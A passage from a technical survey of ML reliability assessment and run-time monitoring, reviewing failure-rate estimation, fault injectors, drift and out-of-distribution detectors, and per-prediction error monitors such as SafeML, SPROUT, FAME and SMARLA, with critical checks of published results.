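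Guerriero (2020), in *Reliability Evaluation of ML systems, the oracle problem*, used two automatic substitutes for labels to estimate how often a network that reads handwritten digits fails. The true failure rate was 4.0%. A set of rules, some written by hand and some learned from data, gave an estimate of 7.7%. A majority vote among three networks gave 1.4%, which was too low because the networks often made the same mistake. Guerriero prefers the rules because underestimating reliability is safer than overestimating it.

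However, two of the rules depended on knowing whether each digit belonged to the lower or upper half of the range, which a tester with unlabelled images would not know. The study also does not link to any code.

### Reliability assessment of classifiers

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) combine the operational profile with robustness tests. They start from the whole system and work out how reliable its classifier must be, using a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of parts lead to failure of the whole. For example, a robot might collide only if its classifier and a backup sensor both fail. If the backup fails independently once in 100 times, a collision target of one in a million allows the classifier to fail once in 10,000 times.

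Their model for estimating the classifier's failure rate has four steps:

1. Divide the possible inputs into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. The distance between the closest examples with different labels sets the maximum size.
2. Estimate how often inputs from each cell occur in use, by smoothing the distribution of a collected dataset.
3. Try random inputs within each cell and record the share that the classifier gets wrong.
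4. Multiply each cell's failure rate by its probability of occurring, and add up the results.

The label for step 3 comes from any labelled example in the cell. Most cells have no labelled examples, so the method uses the classifier's most frequent answer in the cell as the label. If a cell contains examples with different labels, the method assumes the classifier always fails there.

Dong and colleagues first tested the model on points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. They estimated a failure probability of 0.49%, although the classifier got 1.80% of ordinary test points wrong. They attribute the gap to the classifier's robustness. But if the test points followed the operational profile, 1.80% was an unbiased estimate of the failure probability. More likely, their estimate missed errors in cells without examples, because a classifier that is consistently wrong in such a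 cell appears to be always right.

The published upper limit is also doubtful. The formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate. The paper's table gives a variance of 0.000004, so the standard deviation is 0.002 and the limit should be about 0.88%. The table gives a limit of 0.49%, which is the result if 0.000004 is used as the standard deviation. Either the variance or the limit must be wrong.

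Images cannot be divided into cells because there would be far too many cells. Dong and colleagues instead compressed each image to 8 or 16 numbers to estimate the profile, and tested small regions around a random sample of images. Testing took about seven seconds per region for small colour photographs. In a trial with a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs, they retrained the detector on adversarial images, which lowered its average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that such a loss can outweigh the gain in robustness.

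The paper calls its software a prototype, and the public repositories hold the code, models and data for its experiments. A programmer could adapt these, but they are not a finished tool.

Corso and colleagues use "reliability" in a looser sense. They evaluated 521 image classifiers, 234 from earlier work and 287 they trained themselves, on three tasks: identifying animals in camera-trap photographs, land use in satellite images and cancer in tissue samples. They gave each model five scores from 0 to 1, for accuracy, robustness to changed conditions, adversarial robustness, calibration and the ability to recognise out-of-distribution inputs. The average of the five is the model's "holistic reliability" score.

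The five scores were largely independent, so a team can't infer one from the rest. Starting from a network pretrained on a large general dataset raised the overall score by more than 0.1 on the camera-trap task. Altering the training images in varied ways raised it by about 0.08 for the best models, mostly by improving calibration.

The overall score is not a failure probability and does not use an operational profile. A model with four scores of 0.95 and an adversarial robustness of 0 gets an overall score of 0.76, the same as a model that scores 0.76 on all five. The robustness scores are ratios, so a poor classifier can get the maximum robustness score. Corso and colleagues acknowledge that a single number loses detail, and they let users set their own weights. They published their evaluation code, which covers the three tasks in the study.

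### Reliability testing of reinforcement-learning policies

A buyer may receive a control policy as a sealed program or an online service. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an acceptance test for such policies that needs only black-box access. The evaluator runs the policy in a simulator for many episodes, each one attempt at the task, and counts an episode as a failure if the policy does not complete the task or exceeds a safety limit. If only safety violations counted, a policy that gave up immediately would never fail.

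CORE-RL computes a Clopper–Pearson bound from k failures in N episodes. This bound is the highest failure probability still compatible with the result at the chosen confidence. With no failures, this reduces to the calculation that gave 29,956 tests. A policy passes if the bound is at most 5%.

GS and colleagues tested 12 policies, one for each combination of four training algorithms and three simulated robots, running 10,000 episodes per setting. PPO and TRPO optimise only for reward, while the other two algorithms, their "Lagrangian" versions, also penalise safety violations. Only two of the 12 policies passed without added noise. The table shows both, along with three that failed.

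| Robot and algorithm | Task not completed | Safety limit exceeded | Either | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, TRPO | 1.46% | 99.78% | 99.88% | 99.94% | fail |
| Ant, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.81% | 0.00% | 0.81% | 1.04% | pass |
| Car, PPO | 0.00% | 19.52% | 19.52% | 20.44% | fail |
| Car, TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.64% | 3.00% | 4.60% | 5.10% | fail |
| Point robot, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.80% | 2.09% | 2.87% | 3.28% | pass |

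The car's TRPO-Lagrangian policy failed the test even though its observed failure rate was below 5%. If it had kept the same rate over about 20,000 episodes, the bound would have fallen just below the limit.

CORE-RL then adds noise to the policy's sensor readings and actions, and repeats the test at each noise level to map the conditions in which the policy is acceptable. The point robot's TRPO-Lagrangian policy still passed with 10% noise in its actions, but with 10% noise in both actions and sensors it failed in 68% of episodes. The map doesn't show how often each noise level will occur, so a buyer who wants one overall failure probability has to supply those frequencies in an operational profile.

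CORE-RL also bounds the average reward, but too loosely to be of much use. In one setting the point robot earned 21.7 on average, and the method could guarantee only that the true average was above −278. The bound is loose because it depends on the widest range the reward could take. All the tests took place in simulation. They used one trained policy for each combination of robot and algorithm, so they don't show which algorithm is better in general. The paper's code is available through an anonymous link, which is weak evidence that the tool is maintained.

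### Language models

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents HIP-LLM, which estimates the probability that a language model will complete a given number of future tasks without a failure. It sorts tasks into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as Python and C++. It uses results from one subdomain to help estimate reliability in others in the same domain, and weights each kind of task by how often it is expected to occur in use (the operational profile).

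HIP-LLM starts from a range of prior beliefs and reports the range of conclusions they lead to. Suppose a model completes 50 tasks without failure. Someone who initially expected it to fail half the time might now expect a failure rate of 1.9%, while someone who initially expected 1% might now expect 0.7%. After 5,000 tasks without failure, both would expect about 0.02%. A wide range of conclusions indicates that they still depend more on prior beliefs than on data.

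The experiments use benchmark datasets, whose tasks may differ from what users ask for even after weighting. HIP-LLM also assumes that each task starts in a new session with no memory of earlier tasks, so it doesn't apply to most AI agents. Test harnesses for agents use other reliability metrics. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues have published their source code and data.

### Hardware faults

All these estimates rely on the computer carrying out the model's calculations correctly. Radiation or a worn chip can flip a bit, changing a stored 0 to 1 or the reverse. The effect depends on which bit flips. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the last bit of 0.5 gives 0.50000006, while flipping the highest bit of the exponent gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The program may keep running and return a wrong answer without warning, which engineers call silent data corruption.

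A fault injector causes such errors on purpose. *TensorFI* (Chen, Narayanan and colleagues, 2020) describes a fault injector of the same name for models written with Google's TensorFlow framework, which represents a model as a graph of operations, such as additions and multiplications. The tool copies the graph so that each operation in the copy can return a corrupted result. A settings file determines which operations to corrupt, how often, and whether to flip a bit, insert a random value or set the output to zero. The tool needs no labels, because it compares each output with that of a fault-free run. It then calculates the share of injected faults that silently produce a wrong output.

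Chen and colleagues injected 10,000 faults per setting into 11 models. A recurrent network that reads handwritten digits gave a wrong answer less than 1% of the time with one bit flip per run, and about 38% of the time with one flip in every type of operation. In another network, faults in the last steps, which pick the winning class, almost always changed the answer, while faults in earlier additions often did not. A model that steers a car was more sensitive than the classifiers because any large change in its output counts as an error.

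Calculating a failure rate from these percentages also requires the rate of hardware faults. For example, if the hardware has 500 relevant faults in a billion hours and 2% of them lead to a wrong output, there are 10 failures in a billion hours. Chen and colleagues cite this as the maximum for the strictest level of the car safety standard ISO 26262.

TensorFI corrupts only the results of operations while a trained model is in use, so it does not cover faults in stored weights or faults during training. Injecting faults made the models 77 times slower on average, although 10,000 injections usually took only three to four hours.

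Newer fault injectors work with other frameworks. Beyer, Morozov and colleagues released InjectTF for TensorFlow 1 and InjectTF2 for TensorFlow 2 (*Fault Injectors for TensorFlow*, 2020). For PyTorch, now the more common framework in research, *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) describes PyTorchFI, which attaches to a model without changing its structure and runs at almost full speed. PyTorchALFI (Gräfe, Sha and colleagues, *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models*, 2023) builds on PyTorchFI and lets testers save a set of random faults and reuse it on another model.

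Language models need faster injectors because they are so much larger. LLMFI, the tool used in *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), has public source code and works with PyTorch and the Hugging Face Transformers library. A tester can choose the type of fault, the part of the model it affects and when it occurs as the model generates an answer. LLMEI, from *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026), flips bits in both weights and activations. Changing many values at once made its injection step more than 1,000 times faster. *GoldenTransformer* (Howard, 2025) describes a similar framework that can also disrupt a transformer's attention step. It is unclear whether LLMEI or GoldenTransformer is publicly available.

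All these injectors alter values in software, which may not imitate a faulty chip well. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) rejects the approach for this reason and uses Nvidia's NVBit to corrupt individual instructions on the graphics processor. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) extends an existing NVBit-based injector to insert several faults in one run. Simulating the chip itself would be even more realistic, but far too slow for a language model.

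The training study also covers faults during training, which Chen and colleagues ignored because developers train a model once and can check the result. Language models train on thousands of processors, often for weeks, so faults have many more chances to occur. The study injects faults more often than they occur in real training, so it is a stress test and does not estimate a failure rate.

### The released software compared

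The table lists the software with public code. The first four entries are research code, and the others are closer to tools in the strict sense. CORE-RL also needs a simulator.

| Tool | Model access | Training data | Model types | Input types | Tasks | Run-time support | Basis for the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability assessment model for classifiers | black or grey box, depending on the sampling method | a labelled sample that represents the profile | any classifier | tables, images | classification, including the labels of detected objects | none | research code, demonstrated by its developers |
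| Holistic reliability evaluation | white box for some attacks | not required | neural networks | images | classification | none | research code, demonstrated by its developers |
| CORE-RL | black box | not required | reinforcement-learning policies | time series of sensor readings | control | none | research code, demonstrated by its developers in simulation |
| HIP-LLM | black box | not required | language models | text | text generation | none | research code, demonstrated by its developers |
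| TensorFI | white box | not required | neural networks and other TensorFlow models | images; documented for any | classification, regression | none | demonstrated by its developers |
| InjectTF, InjectTF2 | white box | not required | neural networks | mainly images | classification | none | documented |
| PyTorchFI | white box | not required | neural networks | mainly images | mainly classification | none | documented |
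| LLMFI | white box | not required | language models | text | text generation | none | demonstrated by its developers |

None of this software judges individual outputs while a model is in use, but Dong and colleagues suggest re-estimating the operational profile from live inputs, which requires no labels. If the share of foggy scenes rises, for example, a team could recalculate p from the failure rates it measured before release, as long as those rates still hold.

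## Monitors that check a model while it runs

A failure probability describes a model's average performance, so a driver or doctor cannot use it to check whether a particular prediction is right. A monitor runs alongside the model and assesses each output, or each batch of inputs, without access to the correct answer.

Most monitors work in two phases. In the offline phase, before release, the monitor learns what is normal for the model, such as the usual range of its inputs or the neurons it usually activates. In the online phase, the monitor compares new inputs with what it learned and accepts, flags or rejects the model's output.

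When a monitor rejects a model's output, the rest of the system must be able to handle the rejection. *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that brakes when its pedestrian detector is unsure. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so it needs another response.

### Errors caught, correct outputs rejected and delay

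Two rates describe how well a monitor separates right from wrong outputs:

errors caught = rejected errors ÷ all errors

correct outputs rejected = rejected correct outputs ÷ all correct outputs

Suppose a model makes 500 errors in 10,000 predictions, and a monitor rejects 80% of the errors and 5% of the correct predictions. It rejects 400 errors and 475 correct predictions. The system then acts on the remaining 9,125 predictions, of which 100 are wrong, so the error rate among these is 1.1%, compared with 5% without the monitor.

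If the developers improve the model until it makes only 50 errors, the same monitor catches 40 of them and raises about 498 false alarms. The share of its rejections that are justified falls from 46% to 7%. To keep that share from falling as the model improves, a monitor has to reject fewer correct outputs.

A monitor also takes time to compute its result, and a batch monitor must first wait for the batch to fill. When a model controls a machine, the monitor has to raise the alarm early enough for the machine to react.

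### SafeML: comparing batches with the training data

SafeML collects recent inputs in a buffer and measures how far their distribution is from that of the training data. One of its measures is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two samples in the share of values at or below any point. For the samples A = {1, 2, 3, 4} and B = {3, 4, 5, 6}:

| Value | Share of A at or below it | Share of B at or below it | Gap |
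|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The distance is 0.5. It reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the samples don't overlap, so {5, 6, 7, 8} and {101, 102, 103, 104} are equally far from A by this measure. SafeML also offers the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values have moved. It is 4 for the first of these samples and 100 for the second.

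SafeML calculates the distances for each input feature and each predicted class. If the result is below a threshold, the system uses the model's output. If it is slightly above, SafeML can collect more data, and if it is far above, a person can take over.

The original version gave no guidance on batch size or threshold, and *Keep your Distance* proposes a procedure for both. It sets the batch size by power analysis, which calculates how many examples a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. In the textbook case of comparing the averages of two equal groups, with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number per group is:

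n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Here d is the difference between the averages, measured in standard deviations. Detecting a shift of half a standard deviation takes 63 examples, and a shift of a fifth takes about 390.

To set the threshold, developers run the trained model on labelled test data, pick out the examples it gets wrong and measure their distance from a sample of the training data. This distance is the starting threshold. They then raise it in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation and choose the value that best balances catching errors against avoiding false alarms.

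*Keep your Distance* reports a test of this in a driving simulator with safe, moderate and dangerous drivers. A power analysis showed that at most 91 readings were needed, and the researchers raised this to 120, which takes four seconds of driving to collect. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 55 metres in that time. The power analysis also assumes that readings are independent, but consecutive readings are not.

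For one classifier, the average Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from the training data was 0.083 for wrongly classified readings and 0.019 for correctly classified ones. The procedure produced workable thresholds for moderate drivers with every measure except Kolmogorov–Smirnov, but results were much worse for dangerous drivers, for whom a monitor matters most. The test was also easier than real use. A batch counted as good if the classifier got at least 80% of it right and as bad only if the classifier got all of it wrong, so the test did not show how SafeML handles a batch that is half wrong.

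In a second test, on photographs of traffic signs, correct and incorrect classifications were completely separable. However, most of the errors came from a type of sign that the researchers had deliberately left out of training, so the test mainly shows that SafeML can recognise an unknown sign. This version of SafeML compared features from the network's last layer instead of pixels, so it needs white-box access, whereas the original needs only inputs and predicted classes.

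*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) adapts SafeML to judge one image at a time. The method compares an image's red, green and blue values with the training data, and estimates the probability that resampled data would differ at least as much. If that probability is 1% or less for any colour, the system treats the traffic sign as unreliable, and a simulated convoy of self-driving cars falls back to simpler cruise control.

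Even if the probabilities are accurate, this rule flags between 1% and 3% of normal images, depending on how closely the three colours vary together. At 30 images a second, 3% is nearly one false alarm a second. The colour values also don't record where each colour appears, so a 30 sign and an 80 sign produce much the same values.

Arshadizadeh and colleagues list other extensions of SafeML, including versions for time-series prediction, regression and object detection in robotics.

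### Drift and out-of-distribution detectors

Batch comparison is a form of drift detection, which companies widely use to monitor deployed models. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in the relationship between inputs and correct answers. When labels are missing, teams measure drift in the inputs or predictions instead of accuracy.

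Monitoring a model's inputs and predictions instead of its accuracy can miss failures and raise false alarms. If a recession makes borrowers default more often but the applications a bank receives look the same as before, the bank's model makes more errors while its predictions stay the same, and no monitor can detect this without new labels. Conversely, a summer advertising campaign may bring in many young applicants whom the model assesses well, in which case the inputs drift without any loss of accuracy.

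Several open-source libraries detect drift. Evidently compares tables or text with a reference dataset, and Alibi Detect also covers images and time series. NannyML estimates a classifier's accuracy on a batch from its average confidence. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the classifier's calibration, which concept drift can destroy.

Out-of-distribution detectors flag individual inputs that differ from the training data. PyTorch-OOD collects published detectors for neural networks. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, warn that such inputs are not always dangerous and that familiar inputs can be dangerous too. They recommend judging a monitor by whether it detects wrong predictions.

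The cause of an error still matters, because it determines what the system can do next. Ferreira and colleagues describe five causes:

- The model gets a familiar kind of input wrong.
- The input belongs to a class the model does not know, such as a dog on the road when the model has no "dog" class. Asking the model again will not help, because it has no correct answer to give.
- The image is degraded, for example by fog or a faulty camera. Noise reduction or a backup sensor may help.
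- A known object looks unusual, such as a pedestrian in winter clothes to a model trained in summer. Neither noise reduction nor a backup sensor helps.
- An attacker has altered the input. A general-purpose monitor is likely to be fooled too.

Testing only one of these causes, such as the missing traffic sign in the SafeML experiment, therefore gives weak evidence about the others.

### nn-dependability-kit: comparing activation patterns

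*nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) presents an open-source toolbox that checks for unusual responses inside a neural network, which even an ordinary-looking image can produce. The toolbox records which neurons in a chosen layer are active for each training example and stores each pattern as a string of ones and zeros. When the network is in use, the toolbox raises a warning if a new input produces a pattern that is not in the record.

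Suppose a layer has four neurons and training produced the patterns 1011 and 1001. A new input gives 1010, which differs from 1011 in one position and from 1001 in two. The number of differing positions is the Hamming distance. A strict monitor flags the new input, but one that tolerates a distance of 1 accepts it. More tolerance means fewer false alarms but more missed errors.

*Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments* (Sahu, Vállez and colleagues, 2020) describes the monitor's use on a network that looks for signs of diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The monitor compared patterns across 512 neurons. A few images produced patterns absent from the training data, but the network classified each of these images with at least 92% confidence. Sahu and colleagues conclude that confidence is a poor guide to whether an input is familiar. They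 do not show that the monitor catches errors, since the network may have classified the unfamiliar images correctly. The company Ubotica also used the stored patterns to show doctors similar images from the training data, so that the doctors could judge the network's answer themselves.

Developers use the rest of the kit before release. One of its metrics measures how varied a dataset is. Cheng and colleagues describe road scenes by weather (three values), time of day (two), lane (two), curvature (three) and road surface (two), which gives 72 combinations. Six photographs cover at most 8.3% of them. Forty categories with two values each would give about a trillion combinations, too many to collect.

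The kit can instead count pairs of values, such as "rainy and night". The five categories give 57 pairs, and the six photographs cover 32 of them. The kit then suggests which scene to photograph next, in this case a dry right-hand bend on a cloudy night, seen from the inner lane, which would add seven pairs. Covering every pair is achievable, but the data may still lack dangerous combinations of three conditions, such as a wet bend at night.

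Another metric measures how much a model's confidence drops when the kit alters the inputs. Gaussian noise cut the confidence in one traffic sign from 100% to 16.6%. In a project on road tunnels, noise cut a detector's confidence by 95% on average, so the developers trained new models on noisy images. They chose a model that resists camera noise over one that resists snow and haze, which affect only the cameras near the tunnel's ends. They did not use the run-time monitor, because human operators already check the alerts.

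The kit can also prove simple properties. In Cheng and colleagues' example, a network chooses which vehicle a car should follow from a list with ten slots. If only eight vehicles are visible, the network must never choose slot 9 or 10, and the kit checks this for every input within given limits. The retina and tunnel projects did not use this function, because the developers did not understand the learned features well enough to write down a property to prove.

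### SelfChecker, DeepInfer and Prophecy

These three tools try to predict whether a neural network's current answer is wrong.

SelfChecker relies on the assumption that a network often reaches the right answer in an early layer and then sometimes changes it to a wrong one. During the offline phase, it learns which values each layer typically produces for each class. In use, it finds the class that best fits each layer's values and raises an alarm if most of the selected layers disagree with the final answer. It can also suggest a different answer.

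DeepInfer starts from a condition on the output and works backwards through the network to find what must be true of the inputs. For example, if a model computes 2x + 1 and the output must be at least 5, then x must be at least 2. For a real network the calculation is approximate, so DeepInfer uses validation data to decide how many violated conditions are acceptable. It reports each prediction as correct, incorrect or uncertain.

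Prophecy needs examples the network got right and examples it got wrong. For each layer, the tool builds a decision tree that predicts from the neuron values whether the network's answer is correct. It then takes a majority vote across the layers and counts a tie as uncertain.

### The 2024 replication study

In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the published results for SelfChecker and DeepInfer, then ran all three tools on the same models. They used 29 small networks, with 171 to 24,551 parameters each, that choose between two answers based on tabular data. The data came from four datasets on bank customers, credit, house prices and diabetes. The only image model has 2.9 million parameters and classifies small photographs with 80.45% accuracy.

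SelfChecker's results on its own image model nearly matched the published ones. It caught 64.0% of the errors and rejected 3.0% of the correct answers. DeepInfer's results matched for the eight house-price and diabetes models but not for the other 21. The researchers found that DeepInfer's code had a separate script for each model. Some scripts were missing one branch, and others read precomputed values from a file. The researchers gave up on reproducing a second table of results, partly because the names of two models were swapped between folders.

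They then tried each tool on the kind of data it had not been evaluated on. DeepInfer stopped with an error on images because it could not handle their dimensions or some of the network's layers. The researchers got it to work by starting its analysis at an inner layer and skipping the layers it could not process. SelfChecker stopped with an error on tabular data because its density calculation failed, which they fixed with a standard numerical correction. Prophecy ran on both kinds of data without changes.

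To compare the tools, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 if a monitor is always right, 0 if it does no better than guessing and −1 if it is always wrong:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of errors caught, FP the number of correct answers rejected, TN the number of correct answers accepted and FN the number of errors missed.

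| | DeepInfer | SelfChecker | Prophecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran on tables as released | yes | no | yes |
| Ran on images as released | no | yes | yes |
| Published average MCC on 29 table models | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Published MCC on the image model | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| Time to check the test images | 29 s | 1,353 s | 26 s |
| Peak memory on the image model | 28 GiB | 40 GiB | 4 GiB |

Pinconschi and colleagues conclude that DeepInfer performs best on average. They attribute Prophecy's poor score on images to having too few errors to learn from. When they gave it equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, its MCC rose to 0.50.

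The counts behind these scores don't match the study's description of the models. The study reports that DeepInfer caught 597 errors by the first bank model, but that model made only 202. For both DeepInfer and Prophecy, on all 30 models, the reported numbers of errors caught and correct answers accepted add up to the number of answers the model got right. That would happen if the columns for errors caught and correct answers rejected were swapped.

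Swapping the two columns changes the ranking. DeepInfer's average MCC on the table models falls to −0.05, no better than guessing, while Prophecy's falls to 0.21. On the first bank model, DeepInfer would have caught 75% of the errors but also rejected 70% of the correct answers. On the image model, DeepInfer's MCC falls to 0.22, while Prophecy's rises to 0.20 (0.47 with balanced examples).

SelfChecker's counts on images are consistent, so its 0.68 needs no correction. Its counts on tabular data have a different problem, which swapping columns does not fix. They include 538 errors for the first bank model, again more than the 202 that model made. The study is therefore good evidence about which tools run on which data, but its finding that DeepInfer works best is probably wrong.

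SelfChecker took about 0.14 seconds per image on the researchers' server, while a camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves only about 0.03 seconds for each. DeepInfer and Prophecy took about 0.003 seconds.

All three tools are designed for networks that take any type of input, but two of them failed on the first unfamiliar type. A claim that a tool supports "any input" may be true only of the method's mathematics. The code can still assume a certain shape of data or kind of layer, and users find out only when they run it. A table of tools should therefore list the inputs on which someone has run each tool's released software, along with any repairs. Missing support can be easy to add. SelfChecker needed only a small correction to run on tabular data, although this is not evidence that it catches errors there.

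### SPROUT: combining uncertainty measures

SPROUT, the monitor presented by Khokhar and colleagues, wraps around a finished classifier and never looks inside it. The developers call it a black-box monitor, but it needs the probability of every class, which makes it grey-box. It computes up to nine measures of uncertainty for each prediction:

- Two use the classifier's own probabilities: the highest one and the entropy.
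- Four come from other models trained on the same data. Most of these measure whether the other models agree with the classifier.
- One checks whether the classifier gives the same answer for the most similar training examples.
- Two measure how unusual the input is.

A second model, the adjudicator, uses these numbers to accept or reject the prediction. Its inputs are always the same uncertainty measures, so an adjudicator trained on some datasets can work on others. To train one for tabular data, the developers ran nine classifiers on 26 datasets, which produced more than 13 million predictions. They then tested it on five other datasets. A team with a new classifier can download a trained adjudicator but still needs its own training data to set up most of the measures.

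SPROUT's best result was on a dataset of network attacks, where a logistic regression model, a simple kind of classifier, got 22.63% of cases wrong. SPROUT rejected 22.64% of the model's predictions, including all the wrong ones and almost no correct ones. On photographs of food, it cut the errors of AlexNet, a neural network, from 16.7% of all predictions to 3.3%, catching about 80% of them. On photographs of flowers and facial expressions, it caught only a small share of the errors.

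SPROUT also works on unsupervised classifiers, which learn without labels. It cut their errors by at least half, but missed many errors on a dataset from an industrial control system.

On tables, SPROUT gets most of its information from the other models. Measures based on them account for 88% of the importance in the adjudicator's decisions, and the classifier's own probabilities for only 6%. This casts doubt on the logistic regression result, because the models that check the logistic regression classifier include XGBoost, a tree ensemble that is usually much more accurate on tables. If XGBoost can identify nearly every error, the team could use it as the main classifier instead. SPROUT is more useful when a team cannot replace the main model, for example because a supplier provides it.

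Running the other models makes classification four to five times slower. A team can leave out the slowest measures, but SPROUT then catches fewer errors. It does not support regression, which would need a different set of measures.

### Rules for object detectors

The monitors above learn what is normal from data. Engineers can also write rules for what a model's outputs must never do and check the outputs against them as the model runs. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) describes FAME, which turns such rules into small programs. FAME uses the public library RTAMT and signal temporal logic, a notation for describing how measurements change over time.

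One example is a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The rule requires the detector to identify any pedestrian within 30 metres with more than 80% confidence in at least 90% of video frames. The monitor cannot check whether a pedestrian is really there, but it can register when one it has been tracking fades or disappears. In one run, low sun blinded the camera and the detector lost a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor raised an alarm because the pedestrian had disappeared without leaving the area.

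In 100 difficult runs with rain, fog, glare or obstructions, the detector broke the rule 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs. With samples of this size, the true detection rate could be from about 79% to 99%, and the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. The monitor used less than 0.1% of the detector's computing time.

In both missed cases, the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as another object, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that forbids this, but checking it requires knowing whether the object is really a pedestrian, which nobody knows while the car is driving. A workable rule would need other evidence, such as data from a second sensor or movement by an object labelled as a statue.

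### Warnings for control policies

A useful monitor for a reinforcement-learning policy has to predict an accident several steps ahead. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor trained to do this on test episodes, some of which ended in accidents. It uses the policy's Q-values, which estimate the future reward of each possible action. It therefore works only with policies that have Q-values and choose from a fixed list of actions, and not, for example, with one that sets a steering angle on a continuous scale.

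There are too many possible sets of Q-values to learn about each one, so SMARLA groups similar states. It divides each Q-value by a step size and rounds up. With a step of 0.2, states with Q-values of (0.55, 0.71) and (0.45, 0.65) both become (3, 4). In one task, this reduced 115,730 states to 136 groups. A random forest then estimates the probability of an accident from the groups the policy has passed through so far.

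The forest's trees give different predictions, so SMARLA also computes a range around the estimate. The results below are for the most cautious setting, which raises an alarm when the upper end of the range exceeds 50%. Each task had 1,000 test episodes.

| Simulated task | Accidents | Predicted | False alarms | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart balancing a pole | 99 | 99 | 11 | 105 steps |
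| Underpowered car climbing a hill | 132 | 132 | 2 | 74 steps |
| Highway driving | 59 | 40 | 46 | 3 steps |

SMARLA predicted every accident in the two simple tasks. In the highway task, which is closest to a real application, it missed about a third of the collisions, and more than half of its alarms were false. Its warnings came an average of only three steps before the collision.

SMARLA also ignores groups of states that did not occur in its training episodes. Zolfagharian and colleagues chose this because such states were rare in their tests and predictions remained accurate, but they mention stopping the policy when these states occur as the safer alternative. Unfamiliar states may be common after the environment changes, and ignoring them would then mean missing a warning sign.

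### Inputs and tasks the monitors support

Naveed and colleagues reviewed 136 publications, including 36 from outside the academic literature, such as company blogs. They found that methods for monitoring accuracy and drift are much more mature than those for monitoring fairness or privacy, and that there are few automated monitors that teams can adapt to their own needs. Earlier reviews often covered a single field, such as healthcare, language processing or robot perception. The survey by Ferreira and colleagues, for example, covers perception, including image classification, object detection and segmentation.

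Most released tools that judge single predictions support only classification of images or tabular data. Drift libraries support more types of data and tasks because they can compare inputs regardless of what the model does with them.

In the table, "reference data" means a sample of earlier inputs, which need not be the training data.

| Tool | Model access | Training data | Model types | Input types | Tasks | Run-time support | Basis for the entry |
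|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeML | black box; white box for the version that uses a network's last layer | required | any classifier | tables, images, time series | classification, regression, object detection | batches; single images in one version | demonstrated by its developers for classification; documented for the rest |
| Evidently | black box | reference data | any | tables, text | any | batches | documented |
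| Alibi Detect | black box; white box for some detectors | reference data | any | tables, images, text, time series | any | batches; single inputs for outliers | documented |
| NannyML | grey box for classification, black box for regression | reference data with labels | any | tables | classification, regression | batches | documented |
| PyTorch-OOD | grey or white box | required for some detectors | neural networks | mainly images | mainly classification | single inputs | documented |
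| nn-dependability-kit | white box | required | neural networks | images | classification | single inputs | demonstrated by its developers and a partner company |
| SelfChecker | white box | required | neural networks | images; tables after repair | classification | single inputs | demonstrated by other researchers |
| DeepInfer | white box | held-out examples | neural networks | tables; images after repair | classification | single inputs | demonstrated by other researchers, with doubtful accuracy |
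| Prophecy | white box | labelled examples | neural networks | tables, images | classification | single inputs | demonstrated in a study that included two of its developers |
| SPROUT | grey box | required for most measures | any classifier | tables, images | classification | single inputs | demonstrated by its developers |
| FAME | grey box: labels, positions and confidence | not required | any object detector | video | object detection | single inputs, using recent frames | demonstrated by its developers in simulation |
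| SMARLA | grey box: Q-values | labelled test episodes | reinforcement-learning policies with a fixed list of actions | any, since it reads only Q-values | control | single steps | prototype, demonstrated by its developers in simulation |

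## Test harnesses for language models and AI agents

Most monitors that judge single predictions work only on classifiers. Language models write free text, and AI agents use them to carry out tasks in several steps, with tools such as a web browser or a database. Two good answers to the same request can differ in almost every word, so a tester often can't compare the output with a stored answer. The same request can also produce different results on different runs. A model's temperature controls how randomly it picks each token. Even when testers set it to zero, rounding differences and the way a busy server groups requests change some outputs. Many models are also available only through an online interface, so testers can't use white-box tools on them.

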